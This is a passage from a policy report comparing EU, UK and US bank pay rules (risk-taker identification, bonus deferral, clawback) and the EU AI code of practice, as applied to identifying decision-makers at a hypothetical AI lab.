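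The figure of 87 is the more useful comparison because it is close to the 50 people who make or shape the decisions. The closeness is partly a coincidence, since a bank's list includes people with no counterpart at a lab, such as senior traders. Still, the figure shows that a list of 1 or 2 per cent of staff is normal in a regulated industry. The figure of 679 probably overstates how many people an investment firm with 5,000 staff would identify, since larger firms tend to identify a smaller share of their staff.

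The EBA's *High earners Dashboard* (2026) covers everyone in EU banks and investment firms who earned at least €1 million in 2024. There were 2,554 of them, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Banks and the large investment firms under the same rules had 2,266, of whom 2,032 (89.7 per cent) were identified staff. At other investment firms, 229 of the 288 high earners (79.5 per cent) were identified staff.

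These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem that high pay goes with influence over risk, because the law puts anyone earning €1 million on the list unless a supervisor agrees to an exceptional exclusion. The rule would produce high percentages even if many of these people had little influence.

The 234 high earners at banks who were not identified staff are more informative. Of these, 103 worked in investment banking and 43 in asset management. The dashboard does not show why they were not identified, and some may fall under other pay rules. The example lab alone would have about 850 people earning above €1 million who have no direct part in the decisions, more than three times the 234 at all these banks together. Supervisors have never had to handle exclusions on that scale.

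Of the 586 high earners who sat on management bodies as executives, 23 were not reported as identified staff, although the directive counts every member of a management body as such. This may be a reporting error. The EBA (2026) said that data quality problems were delaying its separate benchmarking report and that it would simplify the templates firms fill in.

The thresholds do not rise with pay. The number of high earners grew from 1,957 in 2021, the year of the regulation, to 2,554 in 2024, and the EBA attributed part of the latest rise to firms competing for talent. If pay rises because skills are scarce, a fixed threshold covers more people each year even if the same people control the risk. At AI labs, where the value of shares can change quickly, the number covered could grow much faster.

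### The rule for investment firms

Most investment firms, which trade, give advice or manage money for clients, follow a separate regulation. Investment firms with assets above €30 billion must generally become banks, legally called credit institutions (Regulation Tomorrow, *EBA publishes consultation paper on three draft RTS*, 2026), and so come under the bank test.

The role test in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2154* (2021) covers directors, senior managers, heads of control functions, certain other managers and people who approve new products. It also covers anyone responsible for managing a material risk, and voting members of a committee that manages a material risk the firm faces. The test has no thresholds for loans or trades.

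This last criterion could change who is on the list at the example lab, because it requires only a material risk, while the bank test requires a risk in one of the directive's categories. A supervisor could reasonably decide that a dangerous model is a material risk to the lab and that the training committee manages it. The list would then include the committee's four members. It would also include the safety advisers if a group that votes only on its own recommendations counts as "managing" a risk. A research lead might count as responsible for managing the risks of their own runs, but a lab could plausibly answer that the lead creates those risks and others manage them.

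The regulation also covers staff whose work affects the risk of the assets the firm manages, not only the firm's own risk. Clients own those assets and bear the losses. This is a precedent for a pay rule based on harm to people outside the firm, although clients, unlike the victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack, chose to do business with the firm.

The pay test for investment firms is broader than the one for banks. It covers everyone who earns at least €500,000 and, in firms with more than 1,000 staff, the highest-paid 0.3 per cent. It also covers anyone who earns at least as much as the lowest-paid member of certain groups, including executive directors, senior managers and people who approve new products. If one release voter at the example lab earned €400,000, every engineer who earned at least that much would also be covered.

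Exclusions are easier at the lower end. The firm needs the supervisor's approval only for people who earn at least €750,000 or belong to the top 0.3 per cent, and it can exclude the others on its own assessment. That assessment must compare a person's influence with that of the staff the role test covers, which is a sensible standard for a lab too. But from €1 million, the rule about exceptional circumstances is the same. The example lab would still be left with at least 900 people.

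### Which kind of firm an AI lab resembles

An AI lab pays people more like an investment firm does than like a bank. Variable pay for high earners in 2024 averaged 98.5 per cent of fixed pay at banks and 358.7 per cent at investment firms, according to the EBA. Investment firms have had no cap on this ratio since 2021. The rough estimate for a mid-level lab employee, $600,000 in shares on an assumed salary of $300,000, gives a ratio of 200 per cent if the shares count as variable pay. That is the most a bank could pay, even with its shareholders' approval. A lab under the bank rules would have to raise salaries or cut share awards for many of its risk takers.

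Some investment firms think they have too little in common with banks to share the existing rules. *Response to discussion on the potential review*, a submission to the EBA, objects to using largely the same method to identify staff at firms that trade with their own money, because these firms have no clients, take no deposits and make no loans. AI labs take no deposits and make no loans either, so the same objection applies to using any rule that measures risk by lending or capital on them.

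This does not mean that labs need less regulation. A firm that trades with its own money mostly loses its own money when it fails, but a lab is closer to a bank because outsiders can also bear losses.

The investment-firm role test is the better starting point for identifying staff. It covers material risks in general and does not depend on capital, so it has a reasonable chance of including the training committee. Neither pay test works at the example lab, and the one for investment firms is worse because it has a lower pay threshold and adds a comparison with the lowest-paid risk taker. The UK has reduced its test for banks to a single pay threshold, which is simpler but still uses pay as a sign of influence.

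### Changes under way

Regulation 2021/923 remains in force, but EU pay rules may change soon. In July, the European Commission promised a review of banking rules in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026). The review will include the pay rules, as Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission communication on competitiveness in single banking market* (2026) reported. MLex's *EU Banking competitiveness report and proposals* gives early 2027 as the expected date for draft laws. The Commission has not yet proposed specific changes to the criteria, but because its stated aim is to make EU banks more competitive, a shorter list of risk takers is more likely than a longer one.

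The rules for investment firms look more settled. In October 2025 the EBA (2025) and the EU's securities regulator advised the Commission to limit significant changes to the framework, which they considered fit for purpose. In August 2026 the EBA consulted on how firms should calculate the €30 billion threshold. This threshold affects which of the two tests a large firm must apply.

The 2024 amendments to the directive also require a bank to have a written statement of the role and duties of each director, senior manager and holder of a key function, and a map showing how those duties fit together, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance* (2025). The requirement does not directly concern pay, but a supervisor could use the map to check a bank's list of risk takers. A similar duty for AI labs, if it extended to research leads, would be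 useful even without a pay rule, because each lab would have to write down who can approve a training run.

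## The UK test for banks after the 2025 reform

UK banks no longer have to treat someone as a material risk taker just because they earn a lot. In 2021 the PRA copied the EU's role test and pay thresholds into its own rulebook, with the amounts in pounds. From 16 October 2025 it kept the role test but replaced the thresholds with a single expectation that a bank should consider whether the best-paid 0.3 per cent of its staff are material risk takers. The bank doesn't need anyone's permission to decide that they aren't. At the example lab, the EU's pay test would leave at least 900 people on the list of material risk takers, while under the UK's expectation the lab would be expected to consider 15.

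### From thresholds to one expectation

Before the reform, a UK bank had to list anyone who earned at least £660,000 and, if it had more than 1,000 staff, everyone in its best-paid 0.3 per cent. The directive's separate criterion for high earners in material business units applied from £440,000. The PRA (2025) deleted all these rules in the legal instrument that carried out the reform.

The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), a supervisory statement on how banks should comply with the regulator's rules, sets out the new expectation. A bank should consider whether each employee in the best-paid 0.3 per cent could materially affect its risk, unless the role test already covers that person. It calculates the 0.3 per cent separately for each legal entity and rounds up to a whole number of employees. The old minimum of 1,000 staff no longer applies, so a bank with 300 employees considers one person.

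The PRA also expects a bank to list anyone whose work can expose the bank to a material level of risk, even if that person meets none of the criteria. For example, a foreign exchange trader may have no value-at-risk limit and so fall outside the trading criterion, but could still lose the bank a great deal of money. On the same basis, an AI lab could list a research lead who can launch a large run alone. No threshold or job title triggers this expectation, so it depends on the firm's willingness to apply it.

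The new rules became mandatory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform*. Those banks are now finishing their first year without the thresholds, so it is too early to know how many people they have stopped classifying as material risk takers.

### Why the regulators removed the thresholds

The PRA's *CP16/24* (2024), the consultation that proposed the reform, argued that the EU had designed the thresholds for many different markets and that they did not suit British pay. In the EU's reports for 2017 to 2019, a large majority of people earning at least €1 million worked in the UK. A percentage threshold also adjusts as pay rises, unlike a fixed amount.

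Banks' requests to exclude staff also led the regulators to infer that the fixed amount was probably catching people who did not belong on the list. For the 2023 performance year, 12 large firms asked to exclude 450 people, and supervisors had to review the requests. Most of these people earned more than £660,000, but few were in their firm's best-paid 0.3 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a bank with many high earners has far more people above £660,000 than in its top 0.3 per cent. Banks may also have expected the PRA to refuse requests about their best-paid staff.

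The PRA estimated that pay alone had put about 20 per cent of risk takers at 20 large firms on the list. Its figures for a similar sample imply a total of roughly 10,500 risk takers, so perhaps 2,000 people could leave the list. The PRA did not estimate how many would leave, and it expects banks to keep anyone who can materially affect risk on the list. The case for reform is far stronger at the example lab, where pay alone puts about 98 per cent of the people on the EU list there.

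The regulators received 20 responses to the consultation. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), which set out the final policy, reported that ten respondents supported the single threshold as clearer and simpler, and that all nine who commented on the end of approvals were in favour. One respondent asked for worked examples of how to calculate the top 0.3 per cent, but the PRA declined because banks had already used that threshold for several years. The strong support is unsurprising because the change reduces firms' work and makes recruitment easier.

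The PRA acknowledged that a bank might leave someone who affects its risk off its list of material risk takers. It considered this danger small because the role test would still be compulsory and because it was tightening the rules on who inside the bank oversees the list.

### Who owns the list

The board's non-executive directors, who oversee management, are responsible for how the bank identifies its risk takers. They approve the method and oversee its use. If the bank has a remuneration committee, that committee does this work and consults the risk committee. Whoever is responsible for the bank's overall risk controls, usually the chief risk officer, must regularly oversee both the method and the results. They should also involve the legal and human resources departments, the control functions and the business areas that take the risks.

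The regulators first proposed "active involvement" by the chief risk officer in deciding who goes on the list of material risk takers. After two respondents objected that this was an operational matter, the PRA changed the expectation to oversight. It does not expect the chief risk officer to work on the list day to day.

For each high earner under consideration, the PRA suggests that the bank look at things such as:

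- whether the person can commit the bank's money without further authorisation
- how many risk takers there are above them in the management chain
- whether they are responsible for models and can make decisions about them that materially affect risk
- whether they manage technology projects that materially affect risk

The bank must be able to show why it decided that a person was not a risk taker. The PRA expects it to record that reasoning, the person's role, and who made the decision. A bank with average assets above £50 billion should send the PRA its list of risk takers every year, while smaller banks send theirs on request. The PRA no longer approves exclusions in advance but can check them afterwards.

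### Staff on the list who keep their whole bonus

A bank can pay a material risk taker's whole bonus at once, without using shares, if the person's total pay is at most £660,000 and variable pay is at most 33 per cent of that total. The largest bonus that can qualify is therefore £217,800, up from £44,000 before the reform.

The exemption requires both conditions, so someone on lower pay can face stricter terms. A manager with a salary of £440,000 and a bonus of £210,000 is exempt, because the bonus is 32 per cent of total pay. A colleague with a salary of £120,000 and a bonus of £80,000 is not, because the bonus is 40 per cent. The PRA reasons that people who depend more on their bonus have a stronger incentive to take imprudent risks. Some respondents wanted a 40 per cent limit, or a fixed limit of £220,000 on the bonus, but the PRA refused.

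According to the consultation's figures for 21 large firms, the change raises the exempt share of risk takers from 21 to 29 per cent, an increase of about 900 people. It would exempt few people at an AI lab, because share awards, if they count as variable pay, would probably put most staff well above the 33 per cent limit.

People who have been risk takers for three months or less in the year and received no guaranteed bonus for taking the role are also exempt. The PRA had removed this exemption but restored it after six respondents complained. When an existing employee moves into the role for more than three months of the year, the deferral rules apply only to a share of that year's variable pay proportional to their time in the role.

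These provisions suit a bank, where risks build up gradually, better than a lab that may make its most important decision in one meeting. Suppose a researcher with £600,000 of variable pay joins the release committee on 1 September and votes for a dangerous model in November. The researcher serves 122 days of that year, so the rules apply to about £200,500 of the pay, and the lab must defer 40 per cent of that amount, or about £80,200. A researcher who joined in October and left in early December would have nothing deferred.

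### What happens to a £1 million bonus

All other risk takers now have the same terms. The bank must defer at least 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of variable pay and 60 per cent of anything above it, for at least four years, and release the money no faster than in equal yearly instalments. For a £1 million bonus, the bank must defer at least £468,000, made up of £264,000 from the first £660,000 and £204,000 from the remaining £340,000. Under the old rule it had to defer 60 per cent of the whole amount, or £600,000.

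Under the old rule, the deferred amount also jumped from about £200,000 to £300,000 when a bonus reached £500,000. The regulators had planned only to raise this threshold to £660,000, until three respondents suggested applying the higher rate just to the part of a bonus above the threshold.

Banks must still pay at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments. This minimum used to apply to the deferred and immediate parts separately, but a bank can now put most of the shares in the deferred part and pay more cash at once. The table compares the terms for a senior manager, meaning someone in a top post designated by the PRA. It assumes equal yearly instalments, which could not begin until the third anniversary under the old seven-year rule.

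| Senior manager's £1 million bonus | Old rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Minimum deferral period | 7 years | 4 years |
| Most cash the bank can pay at once | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Still held back after three and a half years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| Still held back after four and a half years | £360,000 | £0 |

For a problem discovered after three and a half years, the amount the bank can cancel has therefore fallen by about three-quarters. The drop is smaller for most other risk takers, because their minimum deferral period was already four or five years.

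The PRA considers pay more closely linked to performance when the deferred part is mainly shares. For someone who decides on AI releases, this arrangement would also strengthen the conflict of interest that Scholl described.

Unlike the EU, the UK does not cap variable pay as a multiple of salary. It abolished its cap in 2023, partly because the cap encouraged higher salaries, which a bank cannot reduce later. A lab with large share awards would therefore meet the UK terms more easily than the EU's.

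### Clawback

For risk takers who are not exempt, a bank must be able to reclaim variable pay for at least seven years after awarding it. For senior managers, it can extend this period to at least ten years if an investigation is under way. For exempt staff, the minimum is five years for deferred pay and one year for variable pay that is not deferred, even if that is the whole bonus.

The bank must make all reasonable efforts to recover pay if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or if the firm or business unit suffers a material failure of risk management. In deciding how much to recover, it considers how close the person was to the failure and how much responsibility they had.

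Banks have rarely cut the pay of the people in charge. PRA staff found that in 80 per cent of the cases where a bank had used malus on some employees, no senior manager lost any pay. Since the reform, a bank must set criteria for cutting the pay of people whom it can reasonably hold responsible because of their role or seniority, and must consider a cut when someone meets those criteria. Some respondents asked what "reasonable" meant, but the PRA declined to add guidance. At a company like OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release, but a lab that followed the banks' past practice would probably punish the team that ran the tests instead.

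### The evidence for four years

The UK first required three years of deferral. In 2015 it raised the minimum to seven years for the most senior managers and five for risk managers, partly because a parliamentary commission had found that banking problems can take a long time to appear. The commission wanted regulators to be able to require up to ten years. In 2024 the regulators proposed five years for senior managers and four for everyone else, and in 2025 they chose four years for everyone.

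The regulators' main evidence is an internal analysis, which found that 70 per cent of adverse outcomes fell within four years of the decision and fewer than half within three. The data came from the pay statements that large firms sent to the regulators between 2018 and 2022. PRA staff had to match entries from two reports and make assumptions, and the PRA called the results "indicative rather than definitive".

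Together, the two figures mean that more than a fifth of the problems surfaced in the fourth year, so modest errors in dating could change the result considerably. The analysis also counts only discovered problems and does not weight them by size, although a few problems that surface slowly can matter more than many that surface quickly. For example, British banks paid fines and compensation between 2011 and 2017 for mis-selling payment protection insurance, and the conduct went back at least a decade.

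The discovery data does not explain why senior managers' deferral fell from the proposed five years to four, because the regulators already had the 70 per cent figure when they proposed five. At that time they considered a longer period for senior managers crucial to the link between seniority and accountability. After the proposal, one respondent supplied data from selected firms where many problems had emerged within three years. The PRA also wanted a simpler rule closer to those of other countries, and it argued that clawback and its other accountability rules would still bind senior managers.

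For the 30 per cent of problems that surface after four years, the regulators rely mainly on clawback, which the FSB identified as the hardest tool to use. They also expect a bank to freeze payments to anyone under investigation, but this helps only if the investigation begins before the bank has paid out all the money.

### Whether a record could exist for AI

A similar record for AI labs would need to include, for each harmful outcome, the date of the decision that led to it and the date somebody discovered the problem. A lab may keep such a record privately, but even a complete one could not yet show whether four years is long enough. Anthropic adopted the first version of its safety policy in 2023, so no decision under it is four years old, and any problem found so far from those decisions was necessarily found within four years.

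The few known cases can mislead about how quickly AI problems appear, because only quick problems could have been observed so far with recent models. The Hugging Face incident, for example, became public in the year it happened. Harm could take much longer to appear if a thief copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without anyone noticing, or if training gave a model a goal that tests did not reveal.

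The banking record exists largely because the pay rules required large firms to report to the regulators on pay and on the events that affected it. After some years, the PRA could use these reports to measure the delays. A pay rule for AI labs could produce the same evidence if it required labs to report the two dates from the start. Until then, any deferral period for labs would be a guess, as the UK's first three-year minimum may also have been.

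### The top 0.3 per cent at the example lab

The role test covers the same 28 people as in the EU and misses the same 22 decision-makers. The lab would also consider its 15 best-paid employees, which could add some of those 22.

| Who the 15 best-paid people are | Added to the list | Total on the list | Decision-makers still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star researchers with no authority, whom the lab leaves off | 0 | 28 | 22 |
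| All 12 research leads and three senior managers | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Fifteen of the 22 people the role test misses | 15 | 43 | 7 |

The first case is the most likely unless labs pay more for authority. If the 15 were chosen at random from the 900 people who earn more than €1 million, and all 22 missing decision-makers were among those 900, the expected number of them in the top 15 would be 15 × 22 ÷ 900, or about 0.4. Research leads probably earn more than most of their colleagues, so the true figure would be higher, but a safety adviser or a training committee member could easily be outside the top 15.

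The UK approach therefore solves the EU test's worst problem at a lab, which is that the list includes hundreds of engineers who have no part in the decisions. It does much less to identify the decision-makers whom the role test misses.

Counting staff by legal entity could produce odd results at an international company. If an American lab employed 400 people at a British subsidiary, the subsidiary would consider its two best-paid employees, who might have nothing to do with decisions made in California. However, the PRA expects a bank to include staff elsewhere in its group who pose a risk to the British firm. For a lab, that could cover the American executives who approve releases.

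### When a lab draws up its own list

If a research lead were among the 15, the PRA's factors would make it hard to exclude that person. Two of the factors, responsibility for models and the ability to commit the firm's resources without further authorisation, describe a research lead at an AI lab almost exactly, although a bank's "models" are mostly tools for measuring risk. To exclude the research lead, the lab would have to write down its reasons, and a supervisor could ask to see them.

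The lab might never write anything down about the research leads outside the top 15, because only the general expectation to list anyone who can create a material risk would apply to them. It could reasonably conclude that a research lead uses computing time within a budget that someone else approved, and that the person who set the budget is the real risk taker. A supervisor who asked for the file would find careful reasons for excluding 15 highly paid engineers and perhaps no mention of the 12 people who can start a large run.

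The lab also has a reason to keep the list short, because being on it makes a job offer less attractive. Banks have the same reason, but their chief risk officers are individually accountable to the regulators. The nearest counterpart at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out a policy that the company wrote and can change. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the safety advisers, who would be the natural people to oversee such a list. Letting a lab draw up its own list would therefore remove a check without the safeguards the PRA relied on for banks.

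If a lab persuaded the government that it was more like an investment firm, it might face even fewer fixed requirements. The FCA's *CP26/27* (2026) proposes a simpler regime to replace the three pay codes for fund managers and investment firms that only the FCA regulates. According to the law firm CMS's *FCA proposes overhaul of remuneration rules for solo-regulated firms*, these firms would no longer have to defer pay or have a remuneration committee, and would only have to consider malus and clawback. The consultation closed in September 2026.

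The lab could shorten the list and make itself safer by requiring the training committee to approve every large run. The 12 research leads could then no longer launch one alone, which is the power that makes them risk takers. The four committee members would control every large run, so a supervisor would need to make sure that they were on the list.

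## The US rule that was never finished

Most leading AI labs are American, and the United States has no binding rule that makes large banks identify their risk takers and defer their bonuses. Congress asked for a similar rule in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law on the financial crisis. Section 956 of the act requires regulators to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to a material financial loss. Regulators had until April 2011 to finish the rule. They proposed versions in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but finished none of them. The 2016 version defines a risk taker in enough detail to apply to the example lab.

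### Three proposals

Six agencies share the job today: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits; and the regulators of national banks, credit unions and housing finance. The first proposal, summarised in the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2011), would have made firms report their incentive pay arrangements and banned arrangements that were excessive or encouraged inappropriate risks.

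The agencies proposed a much more detailed version in June 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Act*, a firm with at least $250 billion in assets would have had to defer at least 60 per cent of incentive pay for senior executives and 50 per cent for "significant risk-takers", generally for four years. For firms with between $50 billion and $250 billion, the minimums were 50 and 40 per cent, generally for three years.

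In May 2024 three of the six agencies proposed the 2016 text again with a new introduction, according to Davis Polk's *Some, but not all, required regulators re-propose incentive compensation rule under Dodd-Frank* (2024). The credit union regulator followed, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not. The proposal never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, because publication required all six agencies, as Reed explained to the FDIC's board in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025). In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew its permission to publish.

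The SEC later moved the rule to its long-term agenda (Dunshee, *Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025). In November 2026 it proposed a large overhaul of its executive pay disclosure rules, which WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes as an attempt to reduce the burden on companies. A short search found no step towards a section 956 rule in 2026, so the rule is probably dormant. The duty that Congress imposed remains, and later regulators could start again. Meanwhile, bank examiners rely on general guidance from 2010.

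### Who counted as a significant risk-taker

The Federal Register's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016) contains the proposal and the agencies' reasons for it. The senior executive category covered anyone who did the work of a listed post, whatever their title. The posts included chief executive, chief risk officer, and head of a major business line or control function.

Other staff could be significant risk-takers only if incentive pay made up at least one-third of their salary and incentive pay combined. Someone with a salary of $180,000 and a bonus of $120,000 would meet this condition, because the bonus is 40 per cent of the total. The agencies reasoned that a smaller bonus would not influence how much risk a person took. Anyone who met the condition counted as a significant risk-taker if they also met one of two tests, on relative pay or on exposure.

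The relative-pay test covered the best-paid 5 per cent of staff at firms with at least $250 billion in assets, and the best-paid 2 per cent at firms with $50 billion to $250 billion. The count excluded senior executives and anyone who received no incentive pay. In the agencies' example, a banking group with 150,000 eligible staff would take its 7,500 best-paid people and identify those who met the one-third condition.

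The agencies chose these percentages after reviewing a limited sample of banks. At the largest banks, the top 5 per cent included managing directors and senior vice-presidents, but also mortgage brokers and financial advisers, whose high pay may only reflect how much they sell. At smaller banks, the top 5 per cent included people who might not individually take significant risks, and the banks had identified only about 2 per cent of their staff as risk-takers.

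The exposure test covered anyone with authority to commit at least 0.5 per cent of the firm's capital over a year, including each voting member of a committee with that authority. It counted what a person was allowed to commit, so a loan officer with a limit of $10 million counted as committing $10 million even after lending only $8 million. The EU's limit applies to each transaction, but the American agencies added up the whole year so that nobody could avoid the test by splitting a large commitment into small ones.

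Adding up daily limits over a year produces odd results for traders. The agencies counted a trader with a $5 million daily limit as able to commit $1.3 billion over 260 trading days, although the trader might buy and sell with the same $5 million each day. At a bank with $5 billion of capital, the threshold would be $25 million, and a trader with a daily limit of only $100,000 would exceed it. The agencies acknowledged that firms may not measure exposure this way and asked for comments.

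The firm or its regulator could have designated anyone else able to expose the firm to a material financial loss. A regulator would generally have had to give notice and let the person and the firm respond.

### The American test at the example lab

Section 956 covers only financial institutions, but a large AI lab could reach its size thresholds. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money alone would put a company's assets above $50 billion for as long as the company held it.

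The one-third condition would exclude almost nobody. An engineer with a salary of $300,000 meets it with $150,000 a year in shares, a quarter of the rough estimate for a mid-level employee. As under the EU rules, the lab could argue that shares without performance conditions are not incentive pay, which the proposal defines as an incentive or reward for performance. If the regulator agreed, almost nobody at the lab would be a significant risk-taker.

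If the shares do count, the relative-pay test picks out about 250 people at the 5 per cent level and 100 at the 2 per cent level. The table assumes that all 20 directors and senior managers count as senior executives, and applies only the pay test to the other 30 decision-makers. In practice, the head of legal would probably count as a senior executive too.

| | Top 5 per cent | Top 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
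| Senior executives | 20 | 20 |
| People the relative-pay test adds | 250 | 100 |
| **Total on the list** | **270** | **120** |
| Of the other 30 decision-makers, number included if pay is unrelated to authority | about 9 | about 3 |
| Fewest people on the list with no direct part in the decisions | 220 | 70 |

Like the UK estimate, the fourth row assumes a random draw, here from the 880 people below senior management who earn more than €1 million. The real numbers would probably be higher, but even if all 30 made the list, most of the people on it would have no direct part in the decisions. The American list is much shorter than the EU's, which would include at least 900 people, and it could miss most of the decision-makers below senior management.

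The exposure test adds nobody, because it covers only credit risk and market risk. The agencies deliberately left out risks that are harder to measure, such as compliance risk. As in the EU, a training run would not count, so neither the training committee nor the research leads would qualify. A regulator could designate them individually, but only for their ability to cause the lab a financial loss, so it could not designate them over a model that harmed outsiders but cost the lab nothing.

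The exposure test is still a useful design to borrow. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing and a rule sets the threshold at 0.5 per cent of that, or $50 million. A research lead who can use $5 million of computing a month, or $60 million a year, would be on the list. A per-run limit would miss this person if no single run cost $50 million. Annual totals also make more sense for computing than for trading, because the lab cannot use the same computing time twice. But an annual total would treat a lead who runs hundreds of small, harmless experiments the same as one who launches a single very large run.

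### Why the agencies never agreed

Each of the six agencies could block the rule by doing nothing, so the support of four was not enough to finish the 2024 proposal. Thomson Reuters reported around that time that the SEC was waiting for the Federal Reserve, and the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) described significant doubt about the Federal Reserve's position. Changes of government made the delay worse. Regulators had expected to finish the 2016 version in 2017, but under the new administration they planned a different proposal and never issued it. If Congress added a pay rule to one of the AI bills now before it, giving the job to a single agency could avoid the need for several agencies to agree.

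Financial firms also fought the rule through comment letters and lobbying. The Center On Executive Compensation, which represents employers, objected in 2016 that the definition covered the highest-paid staff regardless of the risk they posed, and warned that firms would have severe difficulty recruiting and keeping them. It wanted regulators to use general principles or a dollar threshold it considered more reasonable.

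A dollar threshold would be a poor remedy at the example lab, where the EU's threshold covers 1,500 people. The agencies considered one for banks. It would have been easier to apply, because a firm could check one person's pay without ranking everyone's, but it would have ignored pay differences between firms.

Supporters of the rule disliked the relative-pay test for the opposite reason. They pointed out that someone just below the top 5 per cent could take large risks and escape the rule, and they wanted it to cover every significant risk-taker.

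### Silicon Valley Bank and the case for the rule

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and supporters of the rule wrote to the regulators within weeks. The bank had invested heavily in long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. As rates rose in 2022, it ended hedges that protected some of its holdings. Its chief executive's bonus depended on return on equity, a measure of annual profit, and came to $3 million in 2021, about three times his salary. Supporters argued that the bank dropped the hedges partly to keep its profit up, and that executives with several years of bonuses at stake might have insisted on a change in strategy.

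This is plausible but unproven. The supporters thought the bank would have reported a loss for 2022 if it had kept the hedges. But they roughly estimated that the hedges would have cost more than $1 billion, which may not have been enough to wipe out the $1.5 billion profit the bank reported.

The 2016 proposal would also have put fairly little of the chief executive's money at risk. Because the bank had $211 billion in assets, it would have had to defer at least half of the $3 million bonus for three years. By the time the bank failed, it could have released a third of the deferred $1.5 million, leaving $1 million. Any part of that in the bank's shares would have become worthless anyway, so malus would have mattered only for the cash. The chief executive had also made about $2.3 million by selling shares less than two weeks before the failure, and deferring the bonus would not have prevented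 that sale.

The proposal also left the decision to cut deferred pay to the board, and this bank's pay committee had been unwilling to cut bonuses. Some supporters therefore wanted firms to defer the whole bonus for ten years, release it only at the end, and cancel it automatically after misconduct or failure. Under those terms, the bank would still have held all $3 million.

The supporters had better evidence from scandals that lasted longer or involved clear misconduct. Wells Fargo paid more than $3 billion in penalties after staff opened accounts customers had not asked for, and recovered only just over $180 million from senior executives. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on one trader's positions and could take back only about two years of his incentive pay. Both banks had some power to recover pay, but they recovered very little compared with the cost.

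### The clawback rule for listed companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), which brings the company under a different Dodd-Frank pay rule. SEC Rule 10D-1, from 2022, required American stock exchanges to make listed companies adopt a clawback policy (Dickinson Wright, *Framework of Dodd-Frank Act "Clawback" Policy (Finally) Coming into Focus*). If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover the extra incentive pay that executive officers received in the previous three years because of the wrong figures. If an executive received a $2 million bonus and the corrected accounts would have justified only $1.5 million, the company must recover $500,000. The rule covers only executive officers because it is meant to correct pay that depended on wrong accounts, and they run the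 company and answer for its results. Researchers do not prepare the accounts. Shares that vest with time do not depend on reported results, so the rule would not cover them even for an executive. If a lab released a dangerous model but reported its revenue correctly, the rule would not require it to recover any pay.

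## The EU code of practice for AI models

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models commit to assigning responsibility for severe risks, from the board down to the teams that build the models. This commitment has no direct effect on anyone's pay, but the code lists incentives as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk.

### Legal standing

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The code of practice offers one way to do this. Independent experts drafted it, the European Commission published it in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's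 *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not follow the code must show compliance by other means.

Companies can rely on the code as evidence of compliance, but only formal EU standards create a legal presumption of compliance, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so the duty to assign responsibility binds only signatories unless the EU writes it into law. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

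### Models and signatories

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces the relevant part of the code with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed that this part would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

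METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, lists four key risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. All four are harms to the public, so the code avoids a weakness of the bank rules, which mostly measure risk by what the firm could lose.

The code covers training as well as release. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the first main stage of training. Later training by the same company counts as part of the same lifecycle.

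The Commission lists 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on responsibility, is relevant only to signatories with a covered model. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 of the code divides the work of managing severe risks into four responsibilities.

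| Responsibility | Task | Who should hold it | Examples in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or a suitable independent body | Risk committee, audit committee |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and operational managers below them | Head of Research, Head of Product |
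| Support and monitoring | Support and check risk management, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products | Chief Risk Officer |
| Assurance | Report to the board or a similar body on whether the company's processes are adequate | A suitable person or sub-committee, with support from internal audit | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit |

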